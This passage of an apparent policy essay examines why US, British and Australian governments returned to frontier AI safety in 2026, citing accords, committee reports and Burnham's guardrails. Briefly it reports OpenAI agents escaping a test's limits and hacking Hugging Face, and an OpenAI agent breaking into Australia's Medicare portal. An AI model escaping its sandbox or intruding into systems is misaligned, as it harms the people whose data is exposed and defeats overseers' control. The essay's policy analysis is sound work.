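Critics also doubt that the testing is independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had become more closely involved with the government's own testing center, whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center, once the US AI Safety Institute and then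 CAISI, had by then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Federal agencies were therefore examining frontier models more actively than the rhetoric of early 2025 suggested, but under closer political control.

### "Morally binding"

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the one-page document Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a committee on each board to review the findings.

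Trump called the accord "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. On 3 December they set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Outsiders can check in January whether that deadline was met.

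Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September, but it was about terminology. He told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

Much of the 2025 position survived. On the day of the accord, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology and described a race with China in which there was no second place. Neither the June order nor the accord replaced his December 2025 order against state AI laws. He now asked large developers to accept outside audits voluntarily, but Illinois had already adopted a law in July requiring them.

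### Britain from Starmer to Burnham

Keir Starmer's last legislative program, in May 2026, contained no AI bill. Andy Burnham replaced him as Labour leader and prime minister in July. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes his main interests as regional investment and moving power out of London. Burnham promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had already held the job under Starmer.

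For the first few months, ministers avoided promising a law. Members of Parliament (MPs) pressed them after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The committee chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

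He was less open-minded at Labour's conference soon afterwards. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him as refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centers to build it and copyright law stood in the way. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. His argument also didn't address the main danger, since the models that worried MPs came from America and China.

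Burnham changed the tone on 30 November. In a statement, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and declared that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
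- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails. At home he created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government's budget had provided another £500 million, but ministers will divide the money between frontier AI testing, cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

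This is much closer to Bletchley than anything Starmer's government said in 2025. Although he leads Labour, Burnham credited the Conservative Rishi Sunak with founding the AI Security Institute, which suggests that Labour no longer saw safety as a Conservative issue.

### A committee asks for laws

Burnham spoke twelve days after MPs published much tougher proposals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The institute therefore still cannot demand access to a model, require incident reports or block a release.

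The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reports, whistleblower protection and controls on models that companies use internally before release. It recommended targeted laws and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Seven of its eleven members belong to Labour, so the party's MPs and ministers drew different conclusions about legislation from the same events.

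The committee also appealed to growth. It cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth, but argued that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. Labour MPs now wanted a frontier AI law for the sake of growth, which was partly why Labour ministers had delayed one in early 2025.

### Could a law cost Britain access to new models?

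Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a national AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that the difficulty would be if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He thought that no country could pass such a law alone, and that making independent tests compulsory would be counterproductive. Corbett's (2026) Press Association report, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that removing the risks of AI was "not as easy" as legislating.

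His argument is stronger for one kind of access than for another. The AI Security Institute sees some models before release because companies choose to show them. Cavanaugh and Singer report that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos. A company could withdraw this access quite easily, and Washington might be able to as well, depending on what its secret framework allows. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could lead the institute to lose early access to models.

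Developers would have to give up British customers to avoid conditions on ordinary commercial access. The leading developers have not abandoned the EU or California over the mild duties in force there. Britain's much smaller market gives it less leverage, but Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in the country.

Reynolds's fear closely resembles the one that stalled Labour's bill in 2025. Ministers worried then that a law would drive away investment, and in 2026 they also worried that it would keep out the product. Two Labour prime ministers with quite different views of the danger ended up with the same policy on legislation.

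| Measure | United States in 2026 | Britain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric | Mixed: an accord on controls, and a promise never to "stifle" AI | Strong return to severe risks and human control |
| Institutions and budgets | Classified tests of hacking ability; closer White House involvement | New cabinet committee; more money for testing and cyber defense |
| Voluntary commitments | Early access for the government; outside audits | Requests for transparency and cooperation with the institute |
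| Binding rules for frontier developers | None at federal level | None |

Britain's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be binding, but it would place duties on the organizations that hackers attack, not on the developers whose models might help the hackers. Essential services and data centers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

### Australia's Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tougher measures.

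Labor, a center-left party, governed Australia throughout. The breach had no political effect for about three months, until ministers learned of it and reacted. The country's growth rate and its position in the AI race can hardly have changed much that autumn, so Australia is a fairly clear example of an incident prompting a government to act. It is weaker evidence of a return to safety, because the crackdown is only planned and ministers might settle for a voluntary promise, as Trump did.

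### Capabilities, incidents or public opinion?

More capable models seem to have influenced governments before security incidents did. Trump signed his order before the Hugging Face incident and before Australia knew about its breach, so neither can have prompted it. The order also matches the concern about Mythos, since he asked only for tests of hacking ability.

Incidents better explain governments' actions in autumn 2026. The September accord covers companies' internal controls in general, where the failures had occurred. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) links the inquiry to whistleblower testimony and safety experts' resignations. In its later report, the committee argues that breakouts by AI agents had damaged trust.

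*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records Burnham's own reasons. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The institute also acknowledged "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and one recent target was the ministry that pays pensions and benefits. Burnham also said that people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed.

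Researchers who use process tracing look for this kind of evidence, though here it comes from the politician who made the decision. Burnham also needed a theme for the summit he was hosting. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the November letter and attacks may have strengthened a position he already held. The change of leader could also have mattered, but new information seems to have mattered more than the new prime minister's prior beliefs, because Narayan was still resisting a bill in the autumn and Burnham's strongest warnings came four months after he took office.

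Public opinion is the cause whose timing is hardest to establish. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump's September meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. He also announced that executives would spend more on local schools or reduce energy costs near data centers, which matters to voters but is unrelated to frontier safety. Yet majorities in both parties had already favored regulation while Washington was retreating. People probably came to care more about the issue, and incidents were one reason. But Canada's government had already cited public distrust in its June 2026 strategy, before most of the incidents became known.

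These three causes are hard to separate, because an agent has to be capable before it can break into a government portal, and most voters learn what a model can do from news of such incidents. None of the three is a change of party or a fall in economic pressure, which matters more for comparing the two main explanations.

### Why both explanations struggle

If the governing party decided policy, policy in Washington and London should not have changed while the same parties stayed in power. A defender of the partisan explanation could reply that party sets the limits within which a government moves. Republicans who distrust regulation can still accept classified tests by the NSA, and Trump never accepted a binding rule. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the one made about 2025, which was that party explained the direction of policy.

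The return to safety is hard to explain structurally because the pressures on governments had not eased. Trump canceled the May signing because of the race with China, then signed a similar order twelve days later, although the race had not changed. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic saw a path to more than $2 trillion, so governments had more investment to lose than in 2025. Companies also remained well connected. Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford, who had written Labour's growth plan, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency.

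The structural explanation can account for 2026 if its defenders reinterpret the pressures. They might argue that growth now requires trust, and that competition requires a government to see dangerous models before its enemies do. The business committee's report gives this argument some support. But if the same pressure can lead to either less safety policy or more, defenders of the explanation need to predict which one will follow, and nobody did so in 2025.

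The explanation fits governments' decisions on binding rules much better. Britain still would not legislate alone, Trump still ruled out licensing, and the EU's law delaying its high-risk duties took effect in July, after Mythos had alarmed Washington. Alarm changed what governments said, tested and asked of companies, but they were still reluctant to impose costs that their rivals might not.

The idea that other governments followed the US fits the order of events fairly well, since Trump moved in June and Burnham in November. But Burnham's warnings went far beyond Trump's, and he supported them with British evidence. Canada published its strategy two days after Trump's order, too soon to have been a response. More likely, the same few companies' models and failures worried all these governments. Because the American, British and Australian moves probably share this cause, they are not three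 independent confirmations that incidents change policy.

### What the midterms can test

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* argues that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So the result is poor evidence that voters demanded a law on frontier AI.

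The change of control in Congress creates a useful comparison. From January, Democrats instead of Republicans will decide which AI bills reach a vote, while the president, the companies and the rivalry with China stay the same.

| What happens in the new Congress | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Democratic leaders never bring a binding frontier bill to a vote | Industry or competition restrains Democrats too |
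| Both houses pass one, most Republicans oppose it and Trump vetoes it | Party matters a great deal at national level |
| Many Republicans support it and Trump signs | Alarm or public opinion has moved both parties |

A bill that fails would be harder to interpret. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats could want a law and not get one, or they could pass a strict bill as a gesture because they expect Trump to veto it.

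The timing is also a problem because Democrats take over just after a year of incidents. A simple comparison of Congress before and after January 2027 couldn't separate the effect of party from the effect of alarm over those incidents. Republican and Democratic votes on the same bill will be better evidence of the effect of party, but they won't show what a Democratic president would have done in January 2025.
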